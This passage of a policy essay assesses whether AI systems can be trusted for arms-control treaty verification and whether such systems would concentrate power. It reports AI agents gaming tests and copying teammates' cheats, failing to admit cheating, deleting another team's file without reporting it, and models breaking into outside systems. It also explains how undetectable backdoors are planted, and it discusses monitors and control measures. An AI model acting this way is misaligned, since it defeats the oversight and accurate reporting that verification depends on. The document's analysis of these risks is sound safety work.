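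An AI agent with little authority may still have powerful tools. An agent assigned only to rank leads might also be able to open files, query databases and send messages, so a fault could lead it to alter a record. An inspectorate would therefore have to limit the tools and data an agent can access as well as the decisions it may make.

### The case for ordinary validation

The IAEA and the OPCW's working group rely on accuracy tests, human approval and offline computers. There is a good case that these safeguards are enough. Inspectors trust a set of scales because it gives the right reading for known weights. A classifier that sorts photographs has one kind of output and no means of carrying out a plan. If it makes a mistake, an analyst still has to take up the lead and inspectors have to find physical evidence. Waiting for a guarantee that nobody can supply would also leave analysts with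 a million publications they cannot read.

This argument is strongest when errors are scattered roughly at random. Suppose software reads a million publications and wrongly rejects 20 important ones. If analysts check 1,000 rejected publications at random, they have only about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 20. Missing them may be tolerable if they concern many countries, since a weapons programme usually leaves other traces, but it is much more serious if all 20 concern uranium enrichment in one country. An ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish these cases, because the error rate is the same in both.

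Human approval does not fully solve this problem. Pugwash warns that a person who formally approves a recommendation may have only nominal control if AI has selected the information, framed the options or left little time to think. Control is meaningful only if officials understand the system, can challenge its output, have access to independent assessments, and have the time and authority to reject its recommendations.

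Those conditions are hard to meet when an agent has compared 50,000 pages overnight, because checking all of its work could take as long as doing the work without it. Reviewers may also come to trust an agent that has been right many times. An inspectorate could measure how closely they still check its work by inserting errors into some recommendations and counting how many they catch.

For these reasons, validation and approval are least sufficient for the capable agents that could save the most work. Using these agents also requires some evidence about the goals they pursue.

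### How inspectors learn to trust equipment

Arms control has a precedent for instruments that neither side trusts at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a radiation detector that inspectors used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two missiles looked identical from outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons with the detector.

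Before both sides can rely on such a device, the host has to certify it and the inspector has to authenticate it. Certification means the host is satisfied that the device is safe to use near a weapon and will not record or transmit secrets. Authentication means the inspector is satisfied that the device works as designed and that nobody has altered it. These needs conflict because the host does not want the inspector to open the device after certification, and the inspector does not want to leave the device alone with the host.

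One solution is to build several identical detectors and choose among them at random. Suppose the host supplies ten and has secretly rigged two. If the inspector picks one to use and takes three others apart, there is a 13% chance that the inspector uses a rigged detector without finding the other one. Simple parts also help. Physicists at Princeton University built a detector around a 1970s processor, partly because nobody designing a chip then would have thought to sabotage a future warhead inspection.

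Random selection works for detectors because an expert who opens a rigged one has a good chance of recognising what is wrong. It doesn't help with a neural network, because every copy has the same weights, and an expert who sees them all still cannot tell from them what the network will do. Fujimoto and Benz similarly argue that experts can check a physical measurement against objective standards but have no equivalent for AI, and that methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

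The host's half of the problem is easier to carry over to AI. A host can put a model on an offline computer, restrict it to a few fixed answers and cut off its means of sending data, all without understanding the model. The inspector, however, needs to know how the model reaches its answers, or at least that nobody has tampered with them.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The most worrying kind of tampering is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is planted in a system and activated by a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a client who hires a company to train a classifier. The classifier performs well, but the company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make the classifier give whatever answer they want by changing an input very slightly.

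The first method works on any classifier. The company adds a hidden check to the model that looks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If certain small details of an input form a valid signature, the model gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. Testers without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so no practical number of tests would reveal the backdoor. Someone who examined the model's inner workings might still notice the added check.

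The second method hides a backdoor even from people who have the complete model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that start it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

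The second result shows that inspectors with full access to a model may still fail to find a backdoor. It does not cover large language models or the deep networks that analyse satellite images.

To use a backdoor, a state would also need some control over what the model reads. Karsia, the fictional country with the unexplained fermenters, writes its own declarations, so it could hide a trigger in the spacing, the rounding of numbers or the choice of synonyms, and the "as-declared" rule would preserve it exactly. A trigger would be harder to hide in a satellite image taken by another country. Karsia could paint a roof, but it could not control the exact value of each pixel, and a trigger large enough to survive clouds and camera noise might be easier to discover.

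Inspectorates could exploit this weakness by keeping the original declaration and giving the model a copy with standard formatting. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence, which adds random noise to inputs. This defence works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design the trigger to survive it.

A state that can only add false examples to the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If the training procedure can learn the trigger from those labels, a defender can run the same procedure and learn it too. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, no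 backdoor of this kind was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

This is only partly reassuring, because an inspectorate would probably have no examples of the trigger until after an attack. Kaneko's result also does not apply to backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a model's weights or plants through the random numbers used in training. Whoever trains the model is therefore a greater threat to inspectorates than someone who contributes a few false documents.

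### How current models behave

A model can be unreliable even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it. For example, when a declaration leaves out a figure, a language model may make one up. An inspectorate could measure how often this happens by deleting figures from old declarations and checking whether the model flags them as missing.

Another fault is reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

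*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. An agent managing an inspectorate's storage could delete camera footage in the same way.

The percentages would not carry over to verification, because they depend on the chosen scenarios and how easy it is to cheat in them. A model that cheats to finish a task also would not necessarily help a state hide weapons. But there is some reason to think that cheating can lead to worse behavior. InternetUA describes a study, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

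Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The news site CyberScoop reports that models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute failed to acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half described it as wrong when a user challenged them. The institute found no link between cheating and capability, so using a more capable model would not necessarily help.

### How cheating spreads between agents

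Suppose a team of AI agents at the OPCW matches declared exports with declared imports, and an automatic check accepts a case only when the figures agree. In the earlier example of 10 tonnes exported and 7 imported, an agent that reports the figures accurately can't pass the check, but it could pass by changing the 10 to a 7. That would remove the discrepancy inspectors need to see.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a similar situation in programming. Agents had to write code to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed.

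In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Models can apparently learn how to cheat even from a failed attempt.

Some of Vaid's other results suggest precautions. In one experiment, a single cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on their next problem (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not). This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. An inspectorate could therefore start a new agent for each case, keep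 agents from seeing each other's work, and make "unresolved" an acceptable result.

The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming with one faulty test. The results show how a bad automatic check can corrupt a team's work, but not how often this would happen in an inspectorate.

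Groups of agents can also expose cheating. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the software that checked proofs, fake solutions spread to the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints without human prompting. In arms control verification, such complaints would help only if someone read them before acting on the results.

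### What outside reviewers can establish

As of 2026, the closest thing to an alignment guarantee is a developer's own safety argument with an outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

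METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence.

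This conclusion is not very reassuring about an AI verifier, because a model might need great skill to cause a catastrophe but almost none to leave one photograph off a list. Anthropic's report also concludes that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That may be reasonable for a company assessing its own models, but a verifier would be a target for every government with something to hide.

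Reviewers also depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential evidence to study a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept a verifier reviewed on those terms.

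### Possible remedies

The simplest precaution is to use narrow models. Software that only counts aircraft cannot send messages or rewrite a database, and its errors are easier to measure. Using such software greatly reduces the danger that a model will pursue goals of its own, but it does not prevent tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs about hidden backdoors apply to classifiers, and some of the simplest models have the backdoors that are hardest to find.

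Joint training deals with tampering more directly. Governments would agree on the data and the training program, and each would contribute to the random numbers used in training. For example, each could commit to a secret number before they all revealed their numbers and added them together. The total would be unpredictable as long as at least one government chose its number honestly. Each could then repeat the training to confirm that it produced the same model.

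Joint training is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model, which costs far too much for every government to train. Governments could start from an existing public model, but they would inherit anything its developer had planted in it. More training might not remove it, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Joint training also requires an agreed training procedure, so it cannot solve the problem if only one country has the expertise to write one.

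Governments that cannot agree on one model could each supply their own. If three did so and inspectors followed up every site that any of the models flagged, rigging one model would not be enough to hide a site, although it could waste inspectors' time by flagging lawful ones. If inspectors followed up only the sites that all three flagged, rigging any one model to not flag a site would be enough to hide it.

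The verifiers would need to be independent, because systems that make the same errors add little evidence. Three copies of one model would not qualify. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies and that agents which are safe alone may not be safe in a group. Verifiers from different countries could also share a weakness if their developers started from the same public model.

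Staff could test a verifier in daily use by secretly mixing invented violations with real material and counting how many it missed. If it found all 300 planted cases, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of similar cases. But a backdoored system would pass unless a test happened to contain the trigger, and a capable model might recognise an invented case. Cases made by slightly altering real documents would be harder to recognise. Staff would need a sealed record of every planted case so that nobody mistook one for a real accusation.

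The last remedy is to log everything the verifier reads, produces and does. Logs make it possible to find a fault months later, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they were connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

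Logs are therefore useful only if someone searches the right ones, and there are so many that another AI model will probably do the searching. An inspectorate should use a model from a different developer for this. It could not publish the logs, because that would reveal its leads to the states under suspicion, but it could let a panel chosen by member states examine them.

Narrow models, joint training and human checks work best together, and could make extraction and much of the ranking reasonably trustworthy now. They would also reduce the risk from a large model that recommends findings, but could not rule out a well-hidden backdoor or a goal that affects its behavior only in rare cases. The IAEA's ban on AI recommendations is therefore sensible for now.

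### Whose goals should a verifier serve?

An AI verifier could be well aligned and still serve the wrong party. If a government uses AI to analyse its own satellite images, the system will serve that government, and other states can treat the results as evidence from an interested party. An inspectorate has to be more careful about whom its system serves. The IAEA's statute forbids the agency's staff to take instructions from any outside source, including governments. A similar rule for software would forbid the supplier to change a model after delivery unless the inspectorate had tested and approved the new version.

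The verifier could instead obey the inspectorate's staff, who could then correct its mistakes. But a senior official under pressure from a government might tell it to ignore Karsia's fermenters, or to find out where Karsia's vaccine scientists live, and a perfectly obedient verifier would comply.

A verifier aligned with the treaty itself should refuse both requests. But treaties are often vague, and reasonable governments can disagree, for example, about how much of a dangerous microbe a peaceful purpose justifies. A model that followed its own interpretation regardless of theirs would take over a judgment that belongs to governments, and might resist correction when it was wrong.

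A workable compromise would be a written mandate that member states adopt and only they can change. It would list the questions the verifier may examine, the data it may use and the steps that need human approval. Staff would instruct the verifier within those limits and could switch it off at any time. If an instruction fell outside the mandate, the verifier would refuse and record the refusal where other officials could see it, but take no further action. The mandate would not make the verifier obey, but testers could check whether the verifier stays within it. For example, they could order the verifier to suppress leads and count how often it complied.

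## Would an AI verification system concentrate dangerous power?

It could, especially if one government owned both the data and the software. That government could use the system to target a rival's missiles, expand it into general surveillance, control which accusations are made, or make other countries depend on its technology. But weak verification also concentrates power, because it leaves most countries relying on the few with the best intelligence agencies.

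### Counting missiles and targeting them

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state being able to retaliate after a first strike. Silos are easy to target because they do not move. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Mobile launchers are safer because an attacker has to find them first. A system that counts them for a treaty might help an attacker do so.

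Counting and targeting require different information. An inspector needs to know how many launchers a state has on a given day, while an attacker needs to know where each one will be when a warhead arrives. A launcher that can drive at 40 km/h in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after a satellite photographs it.

An attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each. On average ten would survive, and the chance that none would is about one in 38,000. Even if the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher were 99%, at least one would probably survive.

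MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, modelled what it would take to track mobile launchers with radar satellites. The system would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. It would also be vulnerable to countermeasures that are cheap or already available, so MacDonald thinks the system is unlikely to threaten the launchers' survival. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li also doubted that a proposed US radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently. But Li did not consider the missiles safe, because the US arsenal was so large.

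Lieber and Press are more worried about tracking, because drones, ground sensors and faster data processing can add to satellite surveillance. They also argue that arms reductions can be dangerous while these tools are improving, because reductions leave an attacker fewer targets to destroy. On this view, an AI verifier could increase the danger both by making deeper cuts possible and by helping to find the weapons that remain.

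AI might also make the satellites cheaper. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. MacDonald's system would then cost a few tens of billions of dollars. But a tenfold saving looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. At two US rocket companies, production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending, so even if AI reduced all their other costs to zero, they would still have to cut production costs by at least two-thirds. The satellites would also remain vulnerable to cheap countermeasures.

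The 2026 war in Iran gives some evidence that mobile launchers are hard to destroy. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that US intelligence estimated about half of Iran's launchers were intact after five weeks of US and Israeli strikes. Israel's estimate was 20% to 25% because it excluded launchers that were buried or out of reach. In May, *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gave a US estimate of about 70%. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish US think tank, disputes reports that Iran's missile force was largely intact and estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers.

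Iran protected its launchers by keeping them in tunnels and moving them after they fired. Decoys helped in the shorter war of June 2025. Israel claimed to have destroyed 50% to 60% of Iran's 200 to 250 launchers, but The Insider found visual confirmation for only 60, some of which were decoys. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that North Korea will respond to the 2026 war with more decoys, more launchers and many small bunkers. North Korea might also send its launchers into the field earlier in a crisis, which its enemies could mistake for preparations to attack.

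In both wars, the attackers could fly over Iran with few losses. They would be much less able to do that over Russia or China, so satellites alone would probably do worse there. Yet a surprise attack might not require tracking mobile launchers. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep these launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so tracking matters mainly once a crisis has sent them into the field.

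A treaty count at a known base would therefore tell an attacker little new. The greater danger is what AI could learn from years of such counts, including what a launcher looks like under camouflage and which shelters its crew prefers. Under cooperative technical means, the launchers' owner would help supply this knowledge, which would still be useful after the launchers had moved.

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap the number of satellites. This would also limit verification, but the cap might still allow enough satellites for counting and too few for tracking. Checking silos for missile loading requires a satellite pass more than once every 12 hours, far less than the near-continuous coverage needed for tracking. The cap would have to include commercial satellites, and their owners would resist it.

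Inspections of fixed sites raise a similar fear. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that only the IAEA had known the location of the first site struck in June 2025, a plant making reactor fuel, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025). His accusation is unconfirmed, and *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Israel cited its own intelligence for the decision to attack. But it warns that the strikes may convince other states that openness helps their enemies find targets.

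### From watching weapons sites to watching people

A system built to find secret laboratories could grow into one that watches everyone. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 philosophy paper, gives the best-known argument that very intensive monitoring might be necessary. It begins with an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The real bomb needs materials that are very hard to produce, which Bostrom regards as luck. The argument can be set out in five premises:

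1. If technology keeps advancing, someone may eventually discover an equally easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million.
3. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every such person, and no world authority can make all states try.
4. Other precautions would not be enough. Scientists elsewhere would rediscover a secret, and governments could not remove materials that are already everywhere.
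5. A monitoring system would take years to build, but the discovery might give only days of warning.

Bostrom concludes that there is considerable reason to develop much stronger policing and global governance in advance. The strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

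Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

False alarms would be a serious problem. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were dangerous, there would be 8,000 of them. If the AI flagged 99% of them and 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each dangerous one, and still miss 80 people who could each destroy a city. Bostrom suggests that after losing a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require the AI and the officers together to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

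The main objection is that an AI verification system could itself cause a permanent disaster. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in that government, there might be no rival country left to show that a better system was possible. Leaving surveillance cameras switched off until an emergency would reduce the harm to privacy, but the next government could switch them on.

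Other critics question the premises. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups and warns against relying too much on governance. The fourth premise is also weaker when people can foresee a danger. For biology, Bostrom himself suggests narrower measures, such as checking laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA. These would give only partial protection but would not require a camera on every person.

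Even if all five premises are true, they do not justify much surveillance for arms control, because they concern individuals whom no punishment can deter. Treaties bind governments, which usually have something to lose. Bostrom thinks better surveillance might make arms reductions easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would worsen conflict between states. He favours technology that detects secret weapons programmes, which a treaty verifier would do without monitoring whole populations.

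Limits on what data a verifier may collect would be hardest to maintain in biology. A nuclear verifier can concentrate on scarce materials and the plants that handle them, but a small team could do dangerous biological work almost anywhere. A biological verifier might therefore start with laboratories' purchases, then add scientists' travel, messages and medical records. Each kind of data might reveal a violation, so a rule that allowed any useful data would set no limit.

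### Who controls accusations

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help a small group seize power. Coups have traditionally required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI systems that did the work of these people would remove this check. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, secret loyalties planted in a model (a kind of backdoor), and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

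A treaty verifier does not fit this pattern very well. An inspectorate has no army, and whoever captured its software could not use that software to occupy a parliament. Governments would still decide how to respond to the inspectorate's findings. A military system that a state also used for verification would be more dangerous, but mostly because of its weapons and access to other networks.

The pattern fits better when the goal is to control an accusation. Analysts who disagree with their leaders can object, resign or talk to journalists. In April 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the war had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective" for years. The next month, people who knew of classified assessments told The New York Times that Iran still had most of its missiles and launchers. The Pentagon's spokesman attacked the coverage and, according to FDD, the US commander for the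 region called such reports "not accurate". Whoever was right, the public learned of the dispute. If a single AI system loyal to the administration had written the assessments, there might have been nobody to reveal that they contradicted Hegseth's claim.

An official who controls the system could find it easier to hide a violation than to invent one. A falsely accused state has a reason to look for the mistake, but if the official sets the software to ignore an ally's laboratory, outsiders may not know there was anything to find. An inspectorate could reduce this danger by having separate teams that work for different officials examine the same evidence.

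Countries can control accusations without AI. The United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced the 2025 resolution against Iran, which relied on a report that an earlier resolution had requested. RUSI distinguishes these political decisions from the agency's technical work, which it considers credible. That distinction would be harder to defend if one country also controlled the software used for that work.

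### Dependence on one supplier

Fluegel expects President Trump to like the idea of supplying AI tools to poorer members of the biological weapons treaty, partly because it would give America a way to "export its stack of AI technologies".

Many members file no treaty reports, and the tools might help governments with few specialists start filing by doing much of the work. Fluegel does not propose that the United States judge those reports. The proposal would become riskier if AI from the company that supplied the tools later checked the reports. A model that misunderstood a question on the form might make the same mistake when it checked the answer, and the supplier could learn what a government had considered declaring but left out.

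The supplier's government would also gain leverage. Suppose 60 countries used one American system and the US government threatened to withdraw it from any country that voted against a US proposal. Countries that had kept their own staff and records could manage without it, but the others might have to stop reporting or change their vote.

Members could avoid much of this dependence by requiring that countries receive a copy of the model they can run on their own computers, keep their data in a format other software can read, and train people to do the work without AI. A member-controlled fund could pay for a second supplier. These conditions would make the offer less useful for promoting American technology, which might weaken the political support Fluegel hopes to gain.

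### Who should hold the data?

Existing systems distribute verification data in very different ways.

| System | Who holds the data | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban organisation | All members can get the raw recordings | States can check each other's claims | States without experts still depend on others |
| IAEA | The agency keeps states' data confidential | States can share more than they would publish | Other states have to trust the agency's staff and software |
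| National technical means | The state that collected it | Nobody else can block the monitoring | The owner can withhold evidence or use it for targeting |

The test-ban organisation's arrangement, in which all members receive the monitoring data, gives the system's owner the least power over others. It allowed outsiders to search for signs of the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 instead of relying on Washington's claim. But the arrangement works because recordings of ground vibrations reveal few military secrets. If an organisation sent all its members live images of missile launchers, any of them could use the images to target the launchers.

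Keeping inspection data confidential protects the inspected state but concentrates knowledge in the inspectorate. National technical means, such as a state's own satellites, concentrate it further, because the state that owns them decides what to publish and how to count. Two close allies fighting the same war estimated how many of Iran's launchers had survived. One estimate was about twice the other, and outsiders could not repeat either count.

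An AI verification system could limit who holds or sees each kind of data. Members could share seismic recordings and the results of software tests. An inspectorate could hold declarations, while factory records stayed with the host, which would run an agreed model on them. For missile launchers, the parties might share only a total and enough evidence to check it. This would be less convenient than putting everything in one database, but someone who broke into one part would not get the rest.

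### Limits on the system's power

The simplest limit is a rule that officials may use the data only to verify the treaty, but experience in Iraq suggests that a promise is not enough. Inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s, had to sign contracts promising not to reveal data to their governments, according to Global Policy Forum. The United States was nevertheless accused of using the commission to collect targeting intelligence. US officials replied that they had spied only to help the inspectors, Time reported. It remains unclear whether the information guided the bombing of Iraq in December 1998.

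A UN panel later recommended using the organisation's own employees where possible, rather than experts lent by governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM's successor at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies, the Council on Foreign Relations explains. Such a ban has a drawback if it also discourages agencies from giving inspectors tips. It would be better to let agencies send leads but receive nothing in return. Not collecting unnecessary data is safer still, because nobody can then misuse it.

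Joint control would stop one government from changing the system's purpose. For example, five states could each hold part of a digital key, with any three able to approve a new type of search. Two states could not misuse the system or block it on their own. Requiring all five to agree would make misuse harder, but any one state could then veto a search to protect itself or an ally. Joint control would not stop a government from misusing copies of the data it already has.

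Expiry dates would require states to renew the system's authority every few years, so a temporary measure could not become permanent by default. But when New START expired, the United States and Russia kept their satellites and what they had learned, even though they lost the right to inspect each other's bases. An agreement could require states to delete data and models when it ended, though nobody could prove that no copies remained. A state planning to cheat might also wait for the expiry date.

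Outside auditors could check who had searched for what, and whether each search concerned the treaty. This would be the best way to discover that an official was using the system to follow journalists or track missile crews. Because an audit usually comes after the harm, it works best alongside limits that prevent the worst uses. Auditors would need the power to suspend access without the agreement of the government under investigation.

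Purpose limits backed by technical restrictions, together with joint control, would do the most to prevent misuse. All four measures would be much easier to apply to an international system than to a state's own satellites and software, where that state would have to consent to them.

### The power that weak verification leaves in place

Without a shared verifier, powerful states could still use AI to monitor others, and other countries would have less independent evidence with which to judge those states' accusations.

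The invasion of Iraq illustrates the danger. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. RUSI argues that the agency had lost credibility in Washington because it had missed much of Iraq's earlier programme, and that this helped US leaders use their own intelligence to justify the war. Stronger inspections before 1991 might have made the agency harder to ignore, although Washington also had political reasons to invade.

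Private researchers already somewhat reduce the advantage of the best-equipped states. Korda recounts that in 2010 two colleagues without access to secrets estimated the US stockpile at 5,100 warheads, just before the government announced that it was 5,113. Diplomats have told Korda's team that such estimates let them discuss the subject without revealing sensitive information. But high-quality images can be too expensive for individual researchers, and analysts may need years to learn where to look.

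A shared AI verifier could give smaller states more of this ability. It would reduce the concentration of power only if they could examine its evidence and run their own analysis. If they received only conclusions from software that one great power had built, they would depend on that country as much as before, and that country's claims would carry the authority of an international body.
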